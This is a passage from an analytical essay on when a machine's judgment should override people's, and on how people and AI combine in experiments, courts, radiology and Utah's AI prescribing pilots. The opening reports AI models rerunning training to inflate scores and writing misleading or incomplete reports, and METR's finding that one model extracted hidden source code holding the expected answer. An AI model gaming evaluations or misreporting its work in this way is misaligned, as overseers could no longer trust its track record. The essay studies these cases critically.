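When the models struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which made them more likely to get a good score by chance. Even if a method is useless and its scores only vary randomly around an average, the best of ten runs will typically be about one and a half standard deviations above that average. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model it was training. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

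Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, got the best score by building on part of the human method, which it had probably memorised, but did not mention that method in its write-up. Owen and Bye, who had to check all the results themselves, say it is unclear how far the first two models were cheating deliberately, confused, or behaving incoherently.

This is early evidence from one research task, so it cannot show how often models mislead people elsewhere. But it does show the danger of compiling a track record from a machine's own reports, since anyone who believed Fable 5's write-up would have counted a failure as a success.

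### When a second system's check is independent

As machines do more work, people will want other machines to check it. Whether this helps depends on how the second system makes mistakes. Suppose two systems each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and they agree on an answer. The chance that it is right varies a lot:

| How the second system reaches its answers | Chance that a shared answer is right |
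|---|---|
| Its mistakes are unrelated to the first system's | 98.8% |
| It copies the first system half the time, at random | 94.0% |
| It always copies the first system | 90.0% |

The system that always copies is like Goldman's blind follower of a guru, whose agreement adds nothing.

The second system needs its own access to the facts, as well as training that does not share the first system's flaws. Roxanne's dipstick is useful because it touches the fuel, while even a perfect photograph of the gauge would be useless. In Epoch's experiment, a second model that read only Sol's write-up would have found no mention of the repeated runs. A model that could read the transcripts and rerun the training would have had a much better chance of discovering them.

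People can test the checker by planting mistakes and counting how many it finds. This measures how well it catches familiar mistakes, but is less informative about kinds that nobody has thought to plant. The system being checked must also have no way to influence the test. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR says its measure of the model's ability depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating.

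Human evaluators can lack independence too. METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published summary. The summary still included the finding about cheating, which is reassuring, but readers cannot tell whether the review removed other findings.

### Which versions survive

Rewording the rule solves the problems of adoption and adverse advice. These problems defeat the demand that a machine decide everything, but not the version that Grove and Meehl defend, in which people adopt a parole formula, the formula only makes predictions, and court records can be used to check them. Woods's proposal for machine surgeons and drivers is defensible for similar reasons, provided that people appoint the machines and measure the results. AI preemptionism is also defensible in a subject such as radiology, where patients' later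 diagnoses can supply a check. It is harder to defend if the subject includes whom people should believe, because the authority might then reject preemptionism.

Self-certification is the most serious of these problems for a broad handoff, because no rewording can make up for missing independent evidence. Bentham's Bulldog sets conditions, such as trials with lower stakes, that partly address this problem, but they are much weaker checks on moral questions.

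Greenblatt's plan faces the problem each time the systems build a successor. If people have good independent evidence that the first system is trustworthy, its approval of the second is some evidence that the second is too. But suppose each generation has a 95% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, and an untrustworthy one never corrects the fault. After five generations, the chance that the latest system is trustworthy is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, even if the first was certainly trustworthy. An untrustworthy system might also approve its successor, so people would need an outside check somewhere along the chain to discover the failure.

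## Whether there is a third option when person and machine disagree

Limiting a machine's authority to one class of cases, as Grove and Meehl do with their parole formula, avoids the problems of self-reference but not the false-choice objection. That objection starts from the usual way of gathering evidence, in which a researcher tests people working alone against a machine working alone, finds that the machine is right more often, and concludes that the machine should decide. The test compared only those two options, so it could not have supported a third.

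When a person and a machine disagree, a hospital or parole board has options besides always giving one of them the final say. It can assign some cases to the machine and others to people, or ask a second person to review any disputed case. It can also let one side veto certain verdicts, allow appeals, or audit a sample of decisions afterwards.

This is a good objection to the argument that the machine should have the last word because it is more accurate. It is less effective against the stronger version, which adds that people cannot tell which of the machine's verdicts are wrong. If they can't, a human veto will overturn more correct verdicts than wrong ones.

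### The reply that one of them must give way

The psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl gave the classic reply to the false-choice objection in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, a 1989 article in *Science*. They argued that there is nothing to combine when the expert and the formula agree, and that someone has to choose between the two when they disagree. A surgeon, for example, has to either remove an appendix or leave it in.

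Agreement between a person and a machine can change what people should do. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a machine each catch 70% of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. Because the disease is so rare, a flag from only one of them means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the same patient and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance is 83.1%, which may be enough to start treatment.

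Only some decisions require choosing between the person's answer and the machine's. When the answer is a number, it can lie between the two estimates. Suppose a doctor's estimates of a tumour's width are typically off by 5 millimetres and a machine's by 4, with unrelated errors and no tendency to guess high or low. The average of the two is typically off by about 3.2 millimetres. Some decisions can also wait. If a doctor and a machine disagree about whether a wrist is broken, the hospital can put it in a splint and take another X-ray in ten days.

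That leaves yes-or-no decisions that someone has to make now. Dawes and his colleagues are right that one answer must prevail in each of these cases, but it can be the person's in some and the machine's in others.

### Following different sides in different cases

Suppose a doctor and a machine each read 1,000 wrist X-rays. The machine is right on 900 of them and the doctor on 800, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right on 720 X-rays and both wrong on 20. They disagree on the other 260, where the machine is right on 180 and the doctor on 80.

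If nothing distinguishes these 260 cases from one another, the hospital should follow the machine in all of them and be right 900 times. But suppose some signal picks out 60 disagreements in which the doctor is right 40 times. If the hospital follows the doctor in those 60 and the machine in the other 200, it will be right about

720 + 40 + 160 = 920 wrists.

The signal can be fairly crude. When the two disagree, the machine is right 2.25 times as often as the doctor, so the signal has to be more than 2.25 times as common in disputes where the doctor is right as in those where the machine is right. Here it is 4.5 times as common, appearing in half of the former and a ninth of the latter.

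The direction of the disagreement could be enough to show which of the two to trust. Suppose 150 of the wrists are broken. The doctor correctly judges 80% of both the broken and the sound wrists. The machine correctly judges 800 of the 850 sound wrists but only 100 of the 150 broken ones. If their mistakes are unrelated within each group, the totals are the same as before. When the machine reports a break and the doctor sees none, the doctor is right 40 times out of 60. When the doctor sees a break and the machine doesn't report one, the machine is right 160 times out of 200.

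*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes two rules that settle a disagreement according to which side diagnosed a break. Under "diagnostic skepticism", the hospital diagnoses a break only if both the doctor and the machine do. Under "diagnostic alertness", it diagnoses a break if either does. The table also includes a second doctor, as accurate as the first and with unrelated mistakes, who settles only the disputes.

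| Who decides | Broken wrists found (of 150) | Sound wrists cleared (of 850) | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor alone | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| The machine alone | 100 | 800 | 900 |
| Skepticism: both must report a break | 80 | 840 | 920 |
| Alertness: either may report a break | 140 | 640 | 780 |
| A second doctor settles disputes | 128 | 800 | 928 |

Skepticism gets more wrists right than either the person or the machine alone, but it also misses more broken ones. A hospital that thinks a missed fracture is much worse than an unnecessary cast might prefer alertness, even though alertness gets the fewest wrists right overall. Using a second doctor finds more broken wrists than the machine does and clears just as many sound ones, but it requires 260 extra readings. To improve on the machine's total, the second doctor must be right in more than 180 of those 260 disputes, or about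 69%.

### Why a good overall record does not justify a veto

A hospital might want to give a veto to anyone with a good enough record. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, gives an example in which that would be a mistake, involving a single AI agent that checks its own work. One part decides whether to keep a conclusion, such as that a piece of software has a security hole. Another part judges whether the conclusion is justified, and a designer could let this second part veto the first.

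In the example, an outside evaluator has warned the agent about 1,000 of its conclusions, and 900 of them rest on bad reasoning. The first part keeps 140 conclusions, of which 95 are well-founded. Although the second part judges 920 of the 1,000 correctly, giving it a veto would remove more good conclusions than bad ones. The veto matters only when the second part rejects a conclusion that the first part has kept. This happens 101 times, and 57 of those conclusions are good and 44 are bad.

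Most of the second part's correct judgements are on easy cases. In 836 of the 920, it rejects a bad conclusion that the first part has also rejected. Cases where the two parts disagree are different, because the first part keeps a conclusion only when it has some sign that the reasoning was sound, and the second part has no access to that sign.

Agolli invented these numbers and acknowledges that existing research does not establish that any current system works this way. Applying the example to a person and a machine is an analogy, but the arithmetic is the same whoever the two judges are.

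The example is consistent with Grove and Meehl, who showed that the more accurate of two judges must be right in most of their yes-or-no disputes, because the first part of the agent is the more accurate one, handling 950 of the 1,000 conclusions correctly. Grove and Meehl's arithmetic also covers all disputes together, whereas a veto usually applies to one kind. The machine that reads wrists is more accurate than the doctor overall but is wrong in two-thirds of the disputes in which it reports a break. Its higher accuracy therefore does not show that it should have the final say in every kind of dispute, though a doctor's long experience does not justify a general veto over it.

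Agolli would let the second part's objection trigger a check instead of a veto. Suppose reporting a good conclusion earns one point, reporting a bad one loses a point, and checking a conclusion costs 0.2 points. Reporting all 101 disputed conclusions without checking them scores 57 − 44 = 13. Checking them first and reporting only the good ones scores

57 − 0.2 × 101 = 36.8.

Where both parts approve, 38 of 39 conclusions are good, so checking those would cost more than it saved.

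### No rule for settling disputes is safe everywhere

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no general rule for settling disputes comes with a guarantee, whether it averages the two estimates or follows whichever side is more confident.

Peng and colleagues' theorem is about yes-or-no questions on which each side gives a probability. Both sides are *calibrated*, which means, for example, that 80% of the wrists they call 80% likely to be broken are broken. A rule turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no. They call a rule *reliable* if, in every possible setting, it is right at least as often as the less accurate side. They prove that any reliable rule always follows one side, except perhaps when the other is completely certain.

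An example with 150 wrists shows how averaging can go wrong:

| Number of wrists | How many are broken | Doctor's estimate | Machine's estimate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 20 | 0 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 20 | 0 | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 30 | 20 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The doctor and the machine are both calibrated. The doctor gives 100 wrists an 80% chance of being broken, and 80 of them are. The doctor gives another 50 wrists a 40% chance, and 20 of them are broken. The same is true of the machine. If each diagnoses a break whenever its estimate is above 50%, each is right about 110 wrists. Averaging their estimates is right about only 90, because the average is 60% for all 40 disputed wrists, and none of them is broken. Following the more confident side gives the same result.

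The doctor's estimate of 80% is accurate for those 100 wrists as a group but much too high for the 20 on which the machine disagrees. Calibration shows how reliable each side's estimates are in general, but not how reliable they are when the two disagree.

A hospital that had kept records of past disputes would notice that the disputed wrists were never broken. It could then be right about 130 of the 150, which is more than either the person or the machine gets right alone. Researchers call this *complementarity*. The theorem allows for complementarity but shows that calibrated estimates alone can't guarantee it. Peng and colleagues identify two things that can make it achievable: independent mistakes, and data on how the two sides' answers relate to each other and to the truth.

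Campagner and colleagues read the theorem as showing that complementarity is generally impossible for a fixed rule that depends only on how accurate the two sides are. This is a little too strong, since a fixed rule can do well in one setting, as skepticism did with the first 1,000 wrists, though it may then fail in another. If half of those wrists had been broken, with the same error rates, skepticism would have been right about only 761, compared with 804 for the machine and 800 for the doctor. Campagner and colleagues would let the rule depend on the situation, so that each side can correct the other's mistakes case by case.

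The theorem's exception for certainty resembles Meehl's broken leg. A calibrated judge who is certain is always right, so that judge can safely overrule the other. A hospital could therefore let the machine decide and have doctors step in only for obvious mistakes. But the guarantee does not cover a doctor who is only 95% sure, or one who merely feels certain, since people who feel certain are sometimes wrong.

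### People who count the same evidence twice

In practice, a person often sees the machine's answer and then decides without an explicit rule. Amin and colleagues model this as estimating a quantity from many small clues. The person's own estimate is the average of their clues, and the machine's answer is the average of its clues. The *overlap* is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has.

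An ideal user knows how large the overlap is and allows for it. In the model, such a user, given the machine's answer, never does worse than the machine alone, so automating the decision is never optimal. A less careful user treats the machine's answer as if it were independent and counts the shared clues twice. Grundmann had a similar worry about laypeople who add their own reasons to an expert's verdict.

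Suppose the person has 10 clues, plus background knowledge worth another 10, and already has half of the machine's clues. The table gives the average squared error (lower is better) under the model's formulas, on a scale where background knowledge alone scores 1.

| Who makes the estimate | Machine has 12 clues | Machine has 16 clues |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| The machine alone | 0.455 | 0.385 |
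| A person who ignores the overlap | 0.430 | 0.401 |
| A person who allows for the overlap | 0.412 | 0.375 |

Even the careless user does better with the weaker machine than either would alone, but makes the stronger machine's answer worse. The user starts to make the answer worse when the machine has about 14 clues. If the overlap is more than half, the careless user does worse with a weak enough machine than with none. If the overlap is more than three-quarters, for these numbers, the careless user with a machine is never the best choice.

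Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if machines keep improving and people do not learn to use them better. The model does not show how many real users are careless in this way, and it counts only errors, not the user's time. It still gives defenders of machine authority a better argument than accuracy alone, because a person who has useful information can make decisions worse by misusing the machine's information. But the remedy need not be automation, and Amin and colleagues suggest training people, improving the way systems present their answers, and building machines that predict what people are likely to miss.

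### Who decides which cases go to whom

If people sort the cases one at a time, they are choosing each time whether to override the machine, so the sorting is only as good as their ability to tell which overrides are right. If the machine does the sorting, it can hand people the cases it flags as difficult, but it will keep the ones it gets wrong without flagging.

The hospital could instead set the sorting in advance, using a record of a fair number of past disputes. If the doctor has won 40 of 60 disputes of a certain kind, that is reasonable evidence, because a doctor who was right only half the time would do that well less than 1% of the time. Winning 4 out of 6 would show very little. The hospital would need to recheck the sorting whenever the machine, the doctors or the patients change.

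Utah is testing an arrangement that sorts cases between an AI system and clinicians in several ways. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which the system prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients submit health information and photographs of their face, and the system chooses from a list of approved treatments. The company and the state decided much of this sorting in advance. The system may prescribe only topical treatments, such as creams, and does not treat severe acne. Nolla's own clinicians handle other medicines and patients who do not improve, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

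ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of supervision. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review only a weekly sample.

The doctor therefore has final authority in the first stage. In the second, the prescription takes effect first, but a daily review may still catch a mistake before a cream does much harm. In the third, no doctor routinely reviews prescriptions outside the sample, so the machine has close to final authority over them, although the patient can still contact a clinician. The same schedule would be much riskier for a medicine whose first dose could do serious harm.

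Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If they continue to agree at about that rate, the first stage will produce around four disagreements and the second around 20. Those are very few cases for learning who tends to be right when doctor and machine differ. As KSL and ASCO AI in Oncology describe them, the stages also depend on the number of patients treated, with no stated limit on mistakes. But the company sends the state monthly reports that include any outcomes it has observed, and those outcomes could be more informative than the doctors' agreement.

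An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, lets an AI system renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. According to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), the real-time review covers 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs. The difference matters because a good record with blood pressure tablets is little evidence of how the system will perform with antidepressants.

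The Doctronic system itself decides which patients to refer to a doctor. If it finds a patient ineligible for a renewal, it offers a free video consultation. This happened to the Axios reporter, who had recently refilled a normally eligible prescription. In Utah, the system's approvals can be final, but its refusals send the patient to a doctor. This protects patients better against wrongful refusals than against prescriptions that the system should have referred to a doctor. Louisiana does the reverse, since only TIGER's refusals are final.

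People also decide whether to give a machine this authority. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the office needs the cooperation of the agency that regulates the industry to grant an agreement to waive state rules. Even their joint approval may not be enough. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules. She asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review, and whether only a licensed human physician may prescribe.

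### The handoff essay on hybrids

In the handoff essay, published by Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog accepts shared decisions as a temporary stage. In chess, a human and an engine working together could once beat a stronger engine. Bentham's Bulldog expects a similar period for important decisions, until AI systems are clearly better than people, and gives three reasons to prefer a full handoff after that.

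The first argument against a veto is that the better decider will usually be right when the two disagree. Giving an amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would not improve his play. This is convincing if the amateur vetoes every move that looks odd, but less so if the amateur may veto only an obvious accident, such as a mouse slip that drops the queen on the wrong square in an online game. Carlsen would be right in most disputes overall, but that does not show that he would be right in disputes of this kind.

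Bentham's Bulldog also argues that people would ignore the most valuable advice. They already make the moral improvements they don't mind making, so most of their remaining mistakes are ones they are reluctant to correct. If AI systems recommended drastic action to help wild animals, for instance, people would probably refuse. A past society that consulted an AI might have avoided some of its worst mistakes, but would probably have kept others.

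If this is right, people's vetoes would depend more on their preferences than on signs that the machine had made a mistake, and sorting disputes that way would be worse than useless. But people may also resist a recommendation because it is bad. The machine's record on other questions does not show how often they resist for that reason, because these disputes, like Agolli's, are not a fair sample of its verdicts.

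The third reason is that waiting for a person's approval could be dangerously slow. This counts against requiring approval for each decision, but not against every mixed arrangement. People could set limits in advance, let the machine act within them and review the results later, as Utah does with acne creams. That would not help if a single fast decision could do irreversible damage. In that case, people would have to choose between accepting the delay and trusting the machine.

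The essay mainly argues against having a human consult an AI and keep the last word on everything. Its arguments are weaker against giving people the last word on a few kinds of decision. The essay also proposes a mixed arrangement, in which governments would hand over power only if AI systems from several companies agreed on a plan. That agreement would be weak evidence, however, if the companies had trained their systems in similar ways.

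## What trials of shared decisions have found

People can improve on a more accurate machine only if they can tell which of its decisions to overrule. Researchers have tested whether people can do this since the 1960s, but the results are easy to misread because a claim such as "AI helps doctors" can describe different findings.

Suppose a machine reads 90 out of 100 X-rays correctly, and a doctor working alone reads 80 correctly. The doctor then works with the machine's answers on the screen, corrects three of its ten mistakes and overturns eight of its correct verdicts. Together they are right about

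90 + 3 − 8 = 85 X-rays.

The shared decision is right on five more X-rays than the doctor alone and five fewer than the machine alone, and it leaves seven of the machine's mistakes uncorrected. A trial that compares the pair only with the doctor will show an improvement. Someone who favors giving the machine the final say can accept that result, because the machine would have done even better without the doctor. The share of errors caught is a separate measure, because a person could catch most of a machine's mistakes and still make the decisions worse by overturning too many correct verdicts.

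### Clinicians who could see the formula's answer

The 29 clinicians in Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* judged the personality test profiles of 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic. Dawes, Faust and Meehl report in their 1989 article that the clinicians classified about 62% of the profiles correctly on average, the best clinician about 67%, and a simple rule based on a few of the test's scores about 70%.

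Some of the clinicians later received the rule's answer for each profile. They knew how accurate the rule was, and could follow it or ignore it. They generally improved a little, but none matched the rule, so each would have done better by always following it.

The psychologists Leli and Filskov found much the same in 1984 with a different task, identifying progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. Their rule correctly classified 83% of new cases, compared with 63% for inexperienced clinicians and 58% for experienced ones. When clinicians also had the rule's answers, accuracy rose to 68% for the inexperienced group and 75% for the experienced group, still below that of the rule alone.

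Dawes and his colleagues concluded that clinicians find too many exceptions. The professor with the broken leg is a real exception to the formula that predicts cinema visits, but such cases are rare, and almost every patient is unusual in some way. Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 have a decisive feature that the formula leaves out, so its prediction for them is wrong. A clinician notices nine of them, but also sees an exception in 5% of the other 990, or about 50 patients. If the formula is right about 80% of those 50, overruling it corrects 10 mistakes and makes 40 new ones. In total, the clinician corrects 19 mistakes and makes 40. The clinician would break even by seeing exceptions in only 15 of the 990.

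Dawes and his colleagues thought clinicians might gain an advantage if they overruled formulas less often, but said nobody had studied this properly. The two experiments couldn't settle the question because the clinicians worked from the same test results as the rule, so they had no chance to notice something it left out, such as a patient's broken leg. The experiments show only that people add little when they reread evidence a formula has already used.

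### The average of 106 experiments

Later experiments used AI in place of simple rules. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The results are in standard deviations so that experiments with different scoring systems can be averaged. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

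| What the pair is compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people did better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI did better than people | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, when choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, when creating something such as text | +0.19 |

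People usually did better with an AI's help than alone, but the pair usually did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Creative tasks may be an exception, though the gain rests on only 34 measurements and could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that these tasks mix inspired work with routine work, which a person and an AI can divide between them.

Cabrera and colleagues tested people on several tasks, using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, a large improvement that still left them less accurate than the AI alone. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. If their mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, choosing the correct answer whenever the two disagreed would have given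 about 95%, so they came close to the best possible result. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust a machine's answer.

This is a problem for people who hope to answer the case for machine authority by adding a human. That case applies only where the machine is better than the person, and in experiments where it was, the pair usually did worse than the machine alone. But the experiments varied widely, and in more than 95% of the setups the AI gave advice and the person made the final choice. Only three experiments divided the work between person and machine in advance. They showed an average gain of 0.22, with a margin of error so wide that the true effect could be a loss. The pooled result is therefore evidence against giving people a general power to override the machine, but it provides very little evidence about sorting cases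 or limiting vetoes.

The participants also had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the average. In a typical experiment, people judged about 30 cases in one sitting, with no practice and without being told which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback.

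Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, pairs did worse by 0.31 than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. With both, they did better by 0.30, although the likely range includes a small loss. An explanation may persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and feedback would let them learn which explanations to believe.

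None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so those that offered it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Goldberg's clinicians are another reason for caution, since they did not match the rule even with immediate feedback. Berger and colleagues accept that people can learn only if the task contains signs of when the AI is wrong. In three studies that recorded every decision, participants who had such signs gradually learned to side with an AI that was better than they were, which would bring their scores closer to the AI's but not above it.

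Medical studies often compare people working with AI only to people working alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, reports that most found benefits from combining people with AI. The studies defined success inconsistently, and usually measured performance on a short task without tracking patients' outcomes.

### Sending each question to a person or a model

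The experiments in Vaccaro's average predate most of the language models now in use. Two studies from 2026 used newer models and tried to send each question to the person or the model, whichever was more likely to answer it correctly.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues published the first trial in May 2026, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They collected questions that tested expert knowledge, factual accuracy, reading of long texts and detection of deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and the team took its most common answer. At least three members of the public, recruited online, also answered each question, and the team took the majority answer. Both the model and the people rated their confidence. The team used 40% of the questions to work out how confident the model had to be for its answer to stand, then tested the resulting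 rules on the other 952.

The people answered about 49.9% of those questions correctly, and the model about 68.9%. The best combination reached 69.3%, or about four more correct answers out of 952 than the model alone. A study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small, so combining the two may not have helped.

The people were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of questions, so even perfect sorting of questions between them would have raised the score only to about 78%. The sorting was far from perfect, because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating the two. With so little to indicate where the model was wrong, the rules kept its answer on at least 93% of questions.

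Xu and colleagues also tried helping the people with the questions on which the model was least confident, by showing them its two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%, a difference of less than one question out of 122. The help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. People mostly improved by adopting correct answers, and there is no clear sign that they got better at rejecting wrong ones.

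One more hopeful finding was that people and the model tended to make different kinds of mistakes. In one set of deception questions, people were good at noticing attempts at manipulation, while the model was good at noticing technical threats. A hospital or company might be able to use such a pattern to sort cases by type, without relying on the model's confidence.

### A larger test, on tasks from AI safety

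A team with some of the same members tried this in October, in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). They used 3,957 questions of the sort people face when they supervise AI systems, such as whether a plan is dangerous or a model is lying. They gathered 35,613 judgements from 416 people and took the most common answer to each question.

Alone, the people answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and Anthropic's Sonnet model answered 65.3% correctly. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so a perfect sorter would have been right on 78.0%. That possible gain of nearly 13 points over the model is much larger than the gain Xu and colleagues achieved.

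The team tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help. For each one they picked the sorting method that did best on the test questions, which should make the results look better than they are. The combinations still averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sides working alone, though some gained and others lost. Sorting by the content of the question, using the patterns from the May study, caught more of the model's mistakes than one confidence-based method did, but it also overruled more of the model's correct answers.

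Help from the AI made the people less useful as a check. In one version, they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a reason for each. The share they got right changed as follows:

| Questions | People without help | People with Sonnet's candidates |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Those Sonnet got right | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| Those Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

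Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people had begun to make the same mistakes as Sonnet, which a trial that measured only overall accuracy would have missed. With help, they were right where Sonnet was wrong on only about 7% of all the questions, down from 12.7%. Even a perfect method of choosing between their answers and Sonnet's could then have reached only about 72% accuracy.

In a second form of help, Google's Gemini split each question into parts and people handled the uncertain ones. This raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, but people again corrected fewer of the model's mistakes, 21.8% instead of 36.2%. In one set of detailed but unsafe plans, people recognised 89.7% as unsafe without help, 84.9% with Gemini's help and 81.2% with Sonnet's. That drop matters more than overall accuracy for a supervisor whose job is to stop unsafe plans.

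Part of the damage may come from how the team set up the help. The models that gave advice could not search the web, while the models in the comparison could search on two of the question sets. With Sonnet's help, people's accuracy on one of those sets fell by 26.3 points. The team also treats its comparison of helped and unhelped people as observational, so the comparison doesn't prove that the help caused the change.

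The 12.7% figure also doesn't show how often people could correct a model in ordinary work, because the team deliberately chose hard tasks, on which a screening model scored below 70%. Models that do better on these tasks will leave fewer mistakes to correct. The participants were ordinary online workers, and specialists might notice more mistakes.

The study does offer a reason to keep people involved. Sonnet's mistakes overlapped with Gemini's more than with people's. On a set of test questions, a perfect sorter, which picks the right answer whenever either source gives it, would have scored 74.9% choosing between the two models and 78% to 79% choosing between a model and people. Bentham's Bulldog wanted AI systems from several companies to agree before governments hand over power, but on these questions unaided people would have been a more independent check than a second company's model.

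### Letting the machine narrow the choice

Most of these arrangements need someone, or some rule, to decide whom to believe. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer-game experiment that avoided this need. In the game, a wildfire spreads across a map of 100 squares. At each step, the player puts out the fire in one burning square, trying to save as much forest as possible.

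An AI agent rated every possible move, and the player could choose only among moves rated nearly as highly as the agent's top-rated move. The researchers set how close the ratings had to be. The loosest setting allowed every move, and the strictest allowed only the agent's own choice. In effect, the agent could veto bad moves, and the player had the final say among the rest.

The team had 1,600 people play 10 games each. With the best setting, they did about 30% better than people playing alone and 2.31% better than the agent alone. The agent by itself was far better than unaided players, so people improved on a stronger machine, and they did so without having to judge when it was wrong.

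The gain is small and comes from the best of several dozen settings, although other settings also beat the agent. Straitouri and colleagues admit that a toy game may not resemble real work. The method also depends on the agent's bad moves being avoidable. If the short list leaves out the only good option, the player can't choose it. Players would have less to add to a stronger agent, so the researchers would have to find the best setting again, and that setting might leave people no choice at all.

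### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

Laboratory participants lose nothing by being wrong, but bail judges in the United States make real decisions about which defendants to release before trial, often with a risk score that recommends release or detention. *Man and machine (2026)*, a review of research on AI in courts, reports that judges in one study followed such recommendations 70% of the time.

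In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied whether the overrides helped in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges could depart from the score. The judges' one legal aim was to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, meaning a failure to appear in court or a new arrest.

A judge who releases fewer people will see less misconduct, so the team compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, the team asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 70% with the lowest scores.

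Some of those people were in jail, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. But because cases reached the judges more or less at random, a lenient judge released people much like those a strict judge detained, and the team could use the lenient judge's results to estimate the missing ones. This takes some extrapolation, since no judge released everyone, but the results held up under several methods of extrapolating.

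On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Around 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Goldberg found no clinician who could improve on the rule, but these judges had information that the algorithm lacked, such as a defendant's state of mind or finances. The better judges overruled the score about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so they seem to have made better use of the information that wasn't on paper. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing about someone else's arrest for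 a serious violent crime.

Whether a judge and an algorithm together beat the algorithm alone therefore depends on the judge. A court could, in principle, let only the judges who improve on the algorithm override it. But *Man and machine* covers 62 judges, so the estimated 10% who do so are only about six people. That estimate allows for chance, but it is harder to be sure which six they are. They had about as much experience as their colleagues, although they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement, so a court would have to choose them by their results rather than their CVs.

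The findings also concern one city and one scoring tool, in cases starting in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. A newer system that could read about a defendant's health and finances might remove the better judges' advantage. It might also make a new kind of mistake that different judges would be good at spotting.

### Radiologists with AI predictions

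Radiology is a natural test of shared decisions, because radiologists often know things about a patient that an image doesn't show. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) paid 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. Each worked under four conditions: with the image alone, with an AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, or with both added.

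The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though the radiologists moved their estimates towards them. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was very confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI was not given, did make the radiologists more accurate.

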